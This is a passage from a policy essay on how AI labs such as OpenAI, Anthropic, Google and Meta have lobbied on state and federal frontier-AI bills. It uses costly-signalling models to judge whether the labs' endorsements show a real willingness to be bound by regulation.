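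Even this moat would protect the licensed labs only as a group. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the others would still compete with one another on price and quality, so each would get only part of the benefit. If they competed hard enough, the price of Halden's $10 task might still fall to $3.40 in three months, even without a challenger.

A ban on Chinese downloadable models would be easier to enforce against businesses than a licence for every developer, and it would immediately remove the closest open competitor. American start-ups that build products on those models would lose a cheap supplier and have to pay a closed lab or use a weaker model. Amazon would also gain, because Ergo would become the best downloadable model an American company could legally use.

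## What have the labs supported and opposed, and at what cost to themselves?

Since 2024 the leading labs have mostly endorsed rules that place little burden on them, and opposed or tried to weaken the more demanding ones. Anthropic has asked for stricter rules than its competitors have, but the federal bill it drafted in 2026 was weaker than one already before Congress.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Did it look likely to pass? |
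|---|---|---|---|
| California S.B. 1047, 2024 | Opposed it on 21 August | Asked for large changes in July; gave qualified approval on 21 August | Yes in the legislature, but the governor was undecided |
| Ten-year freeze on state AI laws, 2025 | Asked in March for federal relief from state rules | Opposed the freeze in June | Uncertain; the House had passed it |
| California S.B. 53, 2025 | Asked in August for other frameworks to count as compliance; welcomed the law after the governor signed it | Endorsed it on 8 September | Fairly likely; it passed five days later |
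| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Supported it at signing | Criticised it in June; supported it at signing | By then the governor had agreed to sign a softer version |
| Illinois S.B. 315, 2026 | Endorsed it by late May | Backed the bill it grew out of in April | Uncertain in April, likely by late May |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Backed parts of it on 15 September | Circulated its own draft | No |

### Enforcement before harm or after it

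S.B. 1047 would have bound the labs more than any state law since. An early version would have required a developer to set up a safety program before training a model with at least $100 million in computing costs. The developer would also have had to assess the model's risks, subject to an outside audit, before using or releasing it. The bill would have created a state division to oversee these requirements and made operators of large computer clusters check their customers' identities, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

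The state could sue a developer before anyone was hurt. Tests had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, and a lab whose tests fell short could face a large penalty even if its model had done no damage.

On 23 July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told legislators that it didn't support the bill but would if they made all the changes it proposed. The main change was to replace most enforcement before harm with deterrence. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol, but the state would have no say over its contents. Suppose Halden's protocol didn't cover biological weapons. The existing text would have let the state sue when it noticed the gap. Anthropic's version would let the state act only if Halden failed to publish or follow a protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If terrorists then used the model in an attack with mass casualties,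 a court would consider the gap when deciding whether Halden had taken reasonable care.

Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state might require the wrong ones. Its own leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy, and applying it to one product launch still exposed many ambiguities. This is a good argument against detailed rules, but Shavell showed that liability is a poor deterrent for a company that couldn't pay for the harm it caused.

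Although the proposal asked for some weaker rules, Anthropic also wanted developers to share liability for a catastrophe even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued in its letter that a laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using its product, but an AI developer can train a model to refuse. OpenAI later backed an Illinois bill, S.B. 3444, that would have removed much of this liability.

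By August legislators had adopted about half of Anthropic's changes. Anthropic (2024) told the governor in a letter that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It called the burden feasible for companies like itself and noted that the bill largely exempted smaller ones. The final text still allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of a model's training compute for a first serious violation and 30% for later ones. If Halden had spent all of its $400 million on training compute, it could have owed $40 million for a first violation and $120 million for a later one, compared with $1 million per violation under S.B. 53.

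### OpenAI's opposition

On the same day, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its author, Senator Scott Wiener. OpenAI argued that dangers such as biological and nuclear weapons were matters of national security, which federal agencies understood better than California's. It also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state.

Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticize any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, because OpenAI objected to having state agencies enforce the bill but didn't say which safety duty was unreasonable. Its warning that companies would leave California was also weak, because the bill would have covered developers elsewhere that did business in the state.

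OpenAI's preference for federal rules would be more convincing if it had supported a comparable federal bill. Its letter named three bills it had endorsed, which would have given the federal AI Safety Institute a statutory basis, widened access to research computing and paid for AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required it to do anything. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reports that two former OpenAI researchers publicly criticised the company's position, pointing out that Altman had called for regulation and then opposed it when an actual bill was proposed.

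The bill would have imposed much the same duties on Anthropic and OpenAI, yet they gave the governor opposite advice. Its effect on leading labs in general therefore can't easily explain both positions.

### How S.B. 53 came to resemble Anthropic's letter

After the veto, Wiener wrote S.B. 53, and the resulting law looks much more like what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024.

| Anthropic's request | S.B. 1047 as amended in August 2024 | S.B. 53 |
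|---|---|---|
| No new division for frontier models | Granted, but another agency took over some of its powers | Granted |
| Let labs choose what their protocols contain | Partly granted | Mostly granted, though the law lists subjects to cover |
| No identity checks on cloud customers | Refused | Granted |
| 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | Refused | Granted, except when lives are in imminent danger |
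| No whistleblower rules for contractors | Refused | Granted |
| Liability when a poor protocol contributes to a catastrophe | Granted in substance | Left out |

The resemblance doesn't prove that Anthropic caused the changes. A group of experts the governor appointed after his veto also recommended an approach based on transparency, and other companies wanted a lighter bill too. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualified for whistleblower protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

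Anthropic's endorsement of S.B. 53, in the last row, is awkward given its earlier position. In August 2024 it said any frontier AI law needed three things, including an incentive to make safety plans effective. It warned that with transparency alone, a company could publish a very weak plan and risk only public disapproval. S.B. 53 does little to solve that problem. A company could reasonably prefer a partial law to none, but Anthropic still gave up little by endorsing it, since it was already publishing most of what the law required.

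### The fight over state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei opposed this in a June newspaper essay, while the Senate was still considering it. He wanted a federal rule requiring developers of the most capable models to publish their testing methods, safeguards and release criteria. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports his point that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published such policies voluntarily. The rule would therefore have required little new from these three companies, but opposing the freeze exposed Anthropic to stricter future state laws.

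Some critics liked the federal rule but didn't want fifty state versions. One of them, Matthew Mittelsteadt, told Reason that so many transparency laws could make models "less legible". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a free-market group, said the leading state bills went beyond transparency to include audits and sometimes criminal penalties. The Senate removed the freeze on state rules in July by 99 votes to 1. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) predicted that big technology companies would keep pressing to be free of state rules.

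Anthropic was less enthusiastic about New York's RAISE Act. When legislators passed it in June 2025, co-founder Jack Clark said the company had no official position, but he worried that the fines could hurt smaller companies. Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support in December, after the governor negotiated a version closer to California's law. It is hard to tell from their support whether they would have accepted the original.

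Illinois gives a better test, because S.B. 315 requires outside audits. Anthropic supported an earlier bill that became S.B. 315 before the legislature had settled on it, while OpenAI was still backing S.B. 3444. OpenAI had endorsed S.B. 315 by the time it passed, with broad support according to Edinger (2026) in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that the Illinois law follows the California and New York models and is part of a push to build a national framework state by state. This helps explain OpenAI's change since 2024, because if states copy one another, a lab gets something close to the single standard it wanted from Congress.

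### Google, Meta and Microsoft

Google and Meta opposed S.B. 1047 in 2024. Meta had a particular reason to oppose it, because the bill could have made it responsible for some of what people did with the models it released for download. In March 2025 Google asked the White House to support preemption of state laws on frontier AI. Lobbyists for Google, Meta and Microsoft then pressed the Senate to pass the ten-year freeze. Meta called S.B. 53 a positive step only after the governor had signed it.

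In May 2023 Microsoft proposed something much stricter, licences for highly capable models and for the data centres that run them. Microsoft already owned some of the world's largest data centres and could afford such a licence more easily than a start-up could, so its proposal fits the theory of entry barriers better than Altman's. But like Altman's, it never became a bill that Microsoft had to support or oppose.

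The three companies seem to have said much less in public about the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act than OpenAI and Anthropic have, which makes their motives harder to judge. Saying little also has an advantage for them, because a trade association can oppose a bill on their behalf without putting any one company's name on the letter.

### Sacks accuses Anthropic of capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded on social media to an essay in which Clark had described his fear of increasingly powerful AI. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

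Amodei answered a week later. He pointed out that S.B. 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, which is a strong point. He also said that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers. This is only partly convincing, because Anthropic could want many start-ups to build apps on Claude but few to train rivals to it.

Sacks had his own reasons to dislike the company's lobbying. He was a venture capitalist, and Anthropic had opposed the administration's attempts to restrict state laws. But his charge would have been harder to answer in June 2026, when Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed rules for developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. The rules would start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A well-funded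 start-up with no sales would be exempt from the main duties of S.B. 53 but could fall under Anthropic's plan.

The spending test also makes sense for safety, because a company can build a dangerous model before it earns any money. Sacks has continued to argue that such safeguards may burden small companies and independent developers more than others, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

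### Two frameworks in June 2026

OpenAI published its plan for federal regulation eight days before Anthropic published one. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's plan described the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and auditors needed to make the federal rules work. Under such a plan, Congress could override state laws quickly and then take years to replace them.

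Anthropic's framework, published on 10 June, was stricter than any American frontier AI law then in force. It would require developers to submit to independent evaluation and secure their models against theft. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. A fine of 1% of revenue, for example, would be $500 million for a lab with revenue of $50 billion, or 500 times California's maximum for one violation. The government could also block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

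According to The Decoder, Anthropic proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that labs couldn't choose lenient ones. This resembles the random assignment that worked in Gujarat. Anthropic also said Congress should preempt state law only with a law at least as strong as the framework. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the plan would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

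In September OpenAI moved closer to this position. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, backed the part of the FRONTIER Act that would require independent audits, which CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called the company's first support for such a federal mandate. The bill had not moved since July, so OpenAI backed the audits while their passage was still uncertain. But it backed only parts of the bill, which would override the Illinois audits and any stricter version that Massachusetts adopted. A lab that expected states to keep adding audit requirements could support a federal one and still have less to do than if the states had gone ahead.

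### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft differed from the June framework on the most important points.

| | June framework | October draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vets the evaluators | Government and industry set standards; a system rates and assigns evaluators | Nobody; evaluators register and certify themselves | Commerce licenses those who assess the largest labs |
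| Who can block a model | The government, with safeguards against misuse | A federal court, if Commerce makes the case | Commerce, which can act first and hold a hearing later |
| State safety laws | Congress overrides them only with a law as strong as the framework | Overrides rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports | Overrides rules on the same subjects |

Under the draft, a court could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Labs could pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

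Shakeel Hashim, who edits the newsletter Transformer, argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He objected most to the unlicensed evaluators and the difficulty of blocking a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim also pointed out that the draft never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as safe. Because the draft would override state laws, only Congress could make the rules stricter. Hashim did consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and the automation of AI research.

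Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". The draft required courts to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model on sale. Suppose Commerce asks a court to block a Halden model that earns $10 billion a year. Halden can show the judge its lost sales and bring in customers who depend on the model, while Commerce has to describe an attack that hasn't happened. Because the draft also stopped states from suspending models over catastrophic risk, Calvin thought it probably made a blocking order harder to get than under existing law.

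### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company's draft bill put the June framework into legal language for a few offices that had asked for it, and did not contain everything the company wanted (reply quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He conceded that the preemption language needed work and promised to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He said the damage threshold came from California law, and that it might be time to reconsider it.

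He conceded less on blocking. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, so courts should apply a meaningful standard, though not one so high that the government could never use it. He compared this power to urgent orders over workplace or chemical hazards. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*, replied that those dangers are ordinary, while a mistake with frontier AI might be irreversible. Mowshowitz wanted the government to take the model down first and argue in court afterward.

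They disagree mainly about who should bear the risk of a mistake while the case is pending. A lab may lose weeks of sales over a false alarm if officials can act first, but if they have to win in court first, the public may be exposed to a dangerous model for as long as the case takes. Mowshowitz took the danger of official abuse seriously, but thought a formal power with a quick appeal would be better than the improvised one the government had used in June. The FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to that, although it limits appeals against a preliminary order.

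Cimino also said the draft would leave export controls in place. Commerce had used them to force the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, so on his reading the draft might not have prevented a repeat. Stanciuc, however, reports that the draft barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. If Commerce had imposed another export ban for safety reasons, a court would have had to decide whether the export controls or that bar took precedence.

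Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised bill by early December. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would go well beyond the draft. It would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators working inside the labs, and would limit how fast AI systems could improve their successors. According to Michael Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), Amodei now wanted federal law to set minimum standards, so states could add stricter rules.

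On 7 December Amodei said that he hadn't read the October draft and that his team had exceeded its task by turning concepts into a complete text. EconoTimes reports that he also called the preemption language too broad, but said the company's position had not changed. His account is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's first response. A spokesperson had told Politico that the bill represented the framework's proposals and that "these are sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Amodei may well not have read the draft, but the company defended it until critics attacked it.

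### What the labs spend on politics

Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Election spending has been much larger. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, raised $125 million in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was among its main donors, giving his own money rather than the company's. The group chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. Meta set aside about $65 million for its own political groups, which support candidates friendly to the AI industry.

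In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The donation put Anthropic in open opposition to donors from its own industry, but the amount was small for a company that would soon spend that much on computing every few hours.

These sums are also small compared with the cost of a strict rule. In the earlier example, a two-week delay cost Halden about $190 million in sales. A lab that spent $65 million and halved the chance of such a delay would come out ahead. Political spending therefore shows which laws a company cares about, but not whether it wants them for the public's sake.

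### Barriers, weak rules, protection or concern?

A desire to keep out competitors explains little of what the labs supported and opposed. Most of the bills they supported exempted small companies, and the October draft would have done little to shield Anthropic from competition, because cheap, unlicensed evaluators would have saved money for challengers as well as for Anthropic. Microsoft's proposal to license data centres is better evidence of this motive, as is, to a lesser extent, the spending threshold in Anthropic's framework.

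When Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that even if Amodei's concern was genuine, the leading company shouldn't decide how its industry is regulated. Ojha notes in Amodei's defence, in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, that he made similar arguments when OpenAI was clearly ahead. That counts against the idea that he invented the danger to protect a lead, but it doesn't answer Karpf, because a sincere executive can still write rules that suit his own company.

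Google's and Meta's records fit a preference for weak or uniform rules well, and OpenAI's fits fairly well until 2026. All three opposed S.B. 1047, and OpenAI tended to welcome state laws once they were mild or nearly certain to pass. Its support for audit requirements in Illinois and Congress is a real change, because S.B. 53 did not require audits. The Hugging Face attack and the threat of tougher state laws may have made audits seem the less burdensome option.

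Anthropic's record is more mixed. It opposed the freeze on state laws and proposed fines tied to revenue, positions that lost it goodwill in Washington and are hard to explain as attempts to get weak rules. But the October draft had more careful protections for Anthropic against officials than for the public against the company. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thought Anthropic feared the government enforcing rules against it more than the government being unable to enforce them against everyone.

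The dates partly support him. Anthropic published its framework on 10 June, and two days later Commerce sent the letter that took Anthropic's models off the market. The draft, with its demanding court procedure, came after that. But Anthropic had already warned in July 2024 that a state agency with wide discretion might act on its "political agenda", so the letter probably strengthened a fear the company already had.

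## Which endorsements would show that a lab means to bind itself?

An endorsement is good evidence that a lab means to bind itself if the rule would cost the lab more than the lab would gain from protection against competitors, and if the endorsement makes the rule noticeably more likely to pass. Otherwise, a lab that cared only about profit might well have endorsed the rule too.

### Costly signals

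Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, explained how an action can reveal what words can't. He imagined an employer who can't tell good workers, worth 2, from other workers, worth 1. Each unit of education costs a good worker 0.5 and any other worker 1. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A good worker spends 0.75 to earn an extra 1. The other workers would have to spend 1.5 for the same raise, so they don't get the education. The employer can then tell the two groups apart, even if the education taught them nothing useful.

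Education works as a signal because it is less of a burden for good workers. If it were the same burden for everyone, good and bad workers would either all get it or all skip it. A law might cost two labs the same amount of money, but a lab that cares about the public gains something it values when the law passes, so it loses less on balance.

Spence described job seekers who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signals. Labs deal with legislators every year, so a lab might accept one expensive law so that legislators trust it on the next.

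In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from the Georgetown University research center CSET, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied costly signals to AI. They define them as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price if it doesn't keep its word. The report describes four kinds of cost:

- **Tying hands:** a public promise that would be embarrassing to break
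- **Sunk costs:** costs built in from the start, such as licensing requirements or large investments in testing facilities
- **Installment costs:** costs that come later, such as continuing checks on AI systems
- **Reducible costs:** money spent up front that the sender may recover, such as investment in models that are easier to interpret

An endorsement by itself binds a lab only weakly. Altman asked for licensing in 2023 but opposed prior approval two years later. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a company's statement of good intentions can't serve as a signal on its own, because a signal has to correlate reliably with good behavior.

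The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic published a document about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because of its hacking ability. The company gave up sales, which costs more than making a statement and is some evidence of caution. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself so that backing out is impossible or costly, and Anthropic could have released the model at any time. A law would remove that choice, so supporting one can show a willingness to be bound that voluntary restraint doesn't.

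### A test for endorsements

The following test is an illustration, since nobody can measure most of these quantities precisely. Let:

- c be what the rule would cost the lab
- b be the rule's shield value, meaning what its protection from competitors is worth to the lab
- r be the value of the praise the lab gets for endorsing the rule, whether or not it passes
- p be the rise in the chance of passage that the endorsement causes
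- v be the value a sincere lab puts on the rule's benefit to the public

A self-interested lab considers only its own costs and benefits. Endorsing the rule gains it p × (b − c) + r, so it declines when

c − b > r ÷ p

A sincere lab also counts the public benefit. It gains p × (b − c + v) + r, so it endorses the rule when

c − b < v + r ÷ p

Suppose b is 2, c is 5, r is 0.3 and v is 4, in units of $100 million. The rule would then cost the lab $300 million more than the protection is worth.

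| | Endorsement raises the chance of passage by 20 points (p = 0.2) | Endorsement raises it by 5 points (p = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested lab | Loses 0.3, so it declines | Gains 0.15, so it endorses |
| Sincere lab | Gains 0.5, so it endorses | Gains 0.35, so it endorses |

With these numbers, an endorsement distinguishes the two labs only if it raises the law's chance of passing by more than ten percentage points. Below that, the self-interested lab would endorse it too, because the praise outweighs the small added risk that the law passes.

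A refusal is harder to interpret. If v were 1 instead of 4, the sincere lab would also decline at p = 0.2. It might care about the public but think the rule would do little good.

### Doomed bills and certain ones

Exxon's support for a carbon tax shows how a company can benefit from backing a rule it doesn't expect to get. In 2021 an undercover Greenpeace activist recorded Keith McCoy, an Exxon lobbyist, calling that support a "great talking point", according to Unearthed, Greenpeace's investigative outlet. McCoy said nobody was going to propose such a tax. He also said Exxon would support a bill if legislators put one forward, Axios reported in *Exxon lobbyists' unfiltered climate remarks caught on video by Greenpeace* (2021). Outsiders couldn't check whether Exxon would do so without a bill that could pass.

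An endorsement is equally uninformative when a bill is almost certain to pass. If the endorsement raises the chance of passage from 95% to 96%, p is only 0.01, and a self-interested lab will endorse any rule with a net cost below 30.

The company may also use its late support to get a weaker version of the rule. Broockman (2012), in *The “Problem of Preferences”*, found that key business groups opposed Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, but feigned support for reform as its passage became likely in order to promote more limited alternatives. A representative of the National Association of Manufacturers said industry could strongly support one major provision, although the association didn't want the program. The White House invited no business representatives to the signing ceremony in 1965.

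Broockman recommends comparing what a group says at different times and to different audiences. For a lab, that means checking whether it supported a bill before the bill had enough votes to pass, and whether its private drafts match its public proposals. A lab also hedges its endorsement if it pays a trade association to fight the same bill. When Anthropic supported S.B. 53, three large business associations opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

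But an association's members don't always share its position. In *Misrepresented Interests*, the political scientist Peter Swenson argues that scholars of Medicare relied too much on the official positions of national business groups and overlooked deep divisions among businesses. He also thinks they dismissed real support for moderate reform as camouflage. A late endorsement is weak evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't prove that a lab is pretending.

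### Praise can spoil the signal

Legislators and journalists can make an endorsement less informative by praising it too much. If r rises from 0.3 to 0.7 in the example, the self-interested lab endorses the rule even at p = 0.2. Rosenstock raises the general problem that once people know a signal is rewarded, they may send it without doing what it used to indicate.

One remedy is to withhold praise for an endorsement until the bill becomes law. Suppose an endorsement raises a bill's chance of passing from 1% to 6%. Praise worth 0.3 if the bill passes then has an expected value of only 0.018 when a lab decides whether to endorse. The self-interested lab expects to lose 0.15 by making the law more likely, so it declines, while the sincere lab still endorses. Withholding praise doesn't help with a bill that was going to pass anyway.

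The test also applies when a lab opposes a rule that would benefit it. Suppose a safe harbor would save a lab 3, and opposing it brings praise worth 0.3. If the lab's opposition cuts the chance of passage by 20 percentage points, the lab gives up an expected 0.6, so a self-interested lab keeps quiet. If its opposition cuts the chance by only five points, the lab gives up 0.15 and comes out ahead. Anthropic opposed Illinois's S.B. 3444, which would have given it such a benefit, but experts were already telling Munis that the bill was unlikely to pass. Anthropic deserves credit for opposing the bill, but it probably gave up little by doing so.

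### When a costly rule is profitable

Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, argues that leaders can learn more from a biased adviser than from a neutral one if the adviser recommends something unexpected. An AI company that asks for strict rules seems to fit this description. However, legislators have to know what the company's interests are, and climate policy shows how easily they can misjudge them.

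In *The Enemy of My Enemy*, Kennard (2020) examined why American companies lobbied for a 2009 cap-and-trade bill on carbon emissions. Alcoa, an aluminum producer, was among the bill's loudest supporters. Smelting aluminum takes a great deal of energy, but Alcoa had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power, while its competitor Noranda relied on a utility that burned mostly coal. The bill would have cost Noranda far more, and Noranda threatened to move to Mexico if it passed. Across industries, companies were significantly more likely to lobby for the bill if their competitors expected high costs.

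Companies can also misjudge their own interests. Xcel Energy opposed a renewable energy standard that Colorado voters approved in 2004, then found that it hurt competitors with older gas plants more than it hurt Xcel. By 2007 Xcel was campaigning for a stricter standard. So a lab's early complaints about a rule don't reliably measure c − b.

About 60% of the primary aluminum used in the United States was then imported, so foreign competition doesn't rule out this motive. In Kennard's model, a company can support a domestic rule that helps foreign producers if it gains enough at the expense of domestic ones. A leading American lab could likewise support a rule that Moonshot ignores if it expects to gain enough at Amazon's expense.

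A lab may also support rules that apply to its customers. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) reports that Google, Microsoft and others urged the EU to regulate companies that use general-purpose models instead of those that make them. Such a rule can reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer and a company that adapts the developer's AI for a particular use. In some cases, a weak safety requirement for the second company led the developer to spend less on safety, and the finished product was less safe than it would have been with no rule.

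### Which rules would be good signals?

The table rates each rule for a rich leading lab, assuming that small companies are exempt and that the lab's endorsement could affect whether the rule passes. The ratings are judgments, and the last column gives the detail of each law that would most change its rating.

| Rule | Constraint | Shield | Value of an endorsement as a signal | What would change it |
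|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | High | Medium to high | Medium: it is costly, but the lab may want it to delay challengers | Higher if newcomers get quick, subsidised reviews |
| Testing by licensed auditors | Medium | Low | Fairly high: most of the cost falls on the leaders | Higher if officials assign the auditors; lower if the law overrides stricter state audits |
| Disclosure | Low | Very low | Low: leading labs already publish much of what the law requires | Higher if the state sets minimum safety standards for what labs promise |
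| Negligence | Low to medium | Low | Low: courts already apply it | Higher if victims get easier access to the lab's records |
| Strict liability, uncapped | High | Low | High: the richest labs have the most to lose | Lower if labs can make their customers pay the claims |
| Safe harbor | Usually reduces constraint | Low to medium | Very low: it mainly protects the lab | Higher if the lab must take expensive new precautions and loses protection when negligent |
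| Liability cap | Reduces constraint | Low to medium | Very low: it limits the lab's losses | Higher if the cap is very high and comes with strict liability and compulsory insurance |

An endorsement of licensing is the most ambiguous, because a lab that wants oversight and one that wants protection from competitors could back the same bill. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models, suggests using applicants' fees to subsidise small and new firms, and considers the burden on those firms easy to relieve. That is too optimistic about delay, but a leading lab that offered to pay for its challengers' reviews would be much more convincing than one that only endorsed licensing.

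Legislators could ask labs about an existing proposal for strict liability. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) outlines a model bill that would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm without proof of fault. It would apply to harms such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, almost the same level at which S.B. 3444 would have excused labs for negligence. If several developers contributed to a disaster, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them, usually the richest. The bill would also void contracts that make a lab's customers cover its liability.

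Endorsing even this bill would be better evidence from some labs than from others that they mean to bind themselves. Under the bill, a developer that publishes a model for download would stay liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions. OpenAI and Anthropic might benefit from that burden on competitors that publish their models, so their endorsement would be somewhat weaker evidence than one from a lab that publishes its best models.

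### A lab that backs strict liability but wants a cap

In the earlier example, a lab with $100 billion in assets skips a $50 million precaution against a $10 billion accident because its liability is capped at $5 billion. The cap saves the lab only $20 million, but it raises the expected harm from $20 million to $100 million.

A $200 billion cap would change nothing for this lab, because it couldn't pay more than $100 billion anyway. A $20 billion cap would preserve the lab's incentive to prevent the $10 billion accident, but let it keep $80 billion after a $1 trillion catastrophe. Legislators should therefore compare the cap with the lab's assets and with the accidents they fear most.

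They should also check whether the lab still supports the bill if they refuse the cap. If it does, it has endorsed strict liability, but if it withdraws its support, it has endorsed only the capped version, and the test should use the capped cost. If the cap reduces c from 5 to 3 in the numerical example, c − b falls to 1, and a self-interested lab would endorse the bill at p = 0.2 as well.

A lab that asks for a cap on its liability could strengthen its case by accepting something in return, such as compulsory insurance. Nuclear operators accepted strict liability along with their cap, and a lab that couldn't buy unlimited insurance might have an honest reason to ask for the same arrangement.

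### A lab that backs rules it already meets

A rule that requires what a lab already does adds almost nothing to the lab's present costs, so c is close to zero. If competitors don't already meet the rule, b may be positive, and a self-interested lab would then gladly endorse it. The lab may deserve credit for adopting the practice voluntarily, but its endorsement adds little evidence that it means to bind itself.

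A law requiring a safety practice that a lab already follows can still cost the lab money by taking away its freedom to stop. Suppose the practice costs $100 million a year and there is a 30% chance that the lab will want to drop it next year. The law then costs the lab an expected $30 million that year. S.B. 53, though, leaves a lab most of that freedom, because the lab can weaken its framework as long as it publishes and justifies the change.

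Anthropic dropped its 2023 safeguards pledge and replaced it with a promise to slow down only if its leading competitors verifiably did so too. The new promise therefore doesn't bind Anthropic until the others act. The software company NineTwoThree argues on its blog that this condition will never be met because some lab will always carry on, though "never" is too strong.

In 2026, Scott Wiener and other state legislators asked the labs to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, with independent verification, according to Capitol Releases. A lab that says it would slow down if others did has little reason to refuse to negotiate. Signing an agreement with penalties would be much stronger evidence that it means to bind itself than repeating the promise.

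### A lab that wants its competitors slowed because it thinks it is safer

The test works badly for this lab because a rule that delays its competitors both increases its profits and, in its view, protects the public. The lab could sincerely ask for the same rules a monopolist would want.

Anthropic has faced this suspicion over open models. Amodei has long argued that a developer loses control of a frontier model once it publishes the weights. When Anthropic didn't sign a letter supporting open weights in July 2026, critics attributed this to its commercial strategy, The Next Web reported. One of them, Kai-Fu Lee, had his own interest as the founder of an open-model company. Amodei's consistency suggests he believes the argument, but it can't establish that he is right.

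A fair test is whether such a lab would let an outsider decide which labs are safe, with serious consequences for those that fail. Demanding that the lab support a rule that slows only itself would be unreasonable, because if the lab is right about being safer, that rule would put more dangerous companies in the lead.

By Spence's reasoning, a lab's support for an audit law is informative if labs likely to fail the audit would lose by supporting it. Suppose failing costs a lab $500 million, and supporting the law brings $100 million in goodwill and business. A lab with a 5% chance of failing expects to lose $25 million, so it supports the law. A lab with a 40% chance expects to lose $200 million, so it doesn't. An overconfident lab might support the law too, but the audit would then have a good chance of revealing its mistake. Support distinguishes the safer lab from the riskier one only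 if labs can't choose a lenient auditor or write the test themselves.

A lab may also have a legitimate selfish reason to want everyone slowed. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* models two companies and shows that well-chosen minimum standards can make both more profitable and their product safer, because each can count on the other to do its part. The companies would even be willing to pay for such a rule. A lab's support for it would be little evidence of sincerity, but legislators should want the rule anyway.

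### What if the cheaper rule protects people better?

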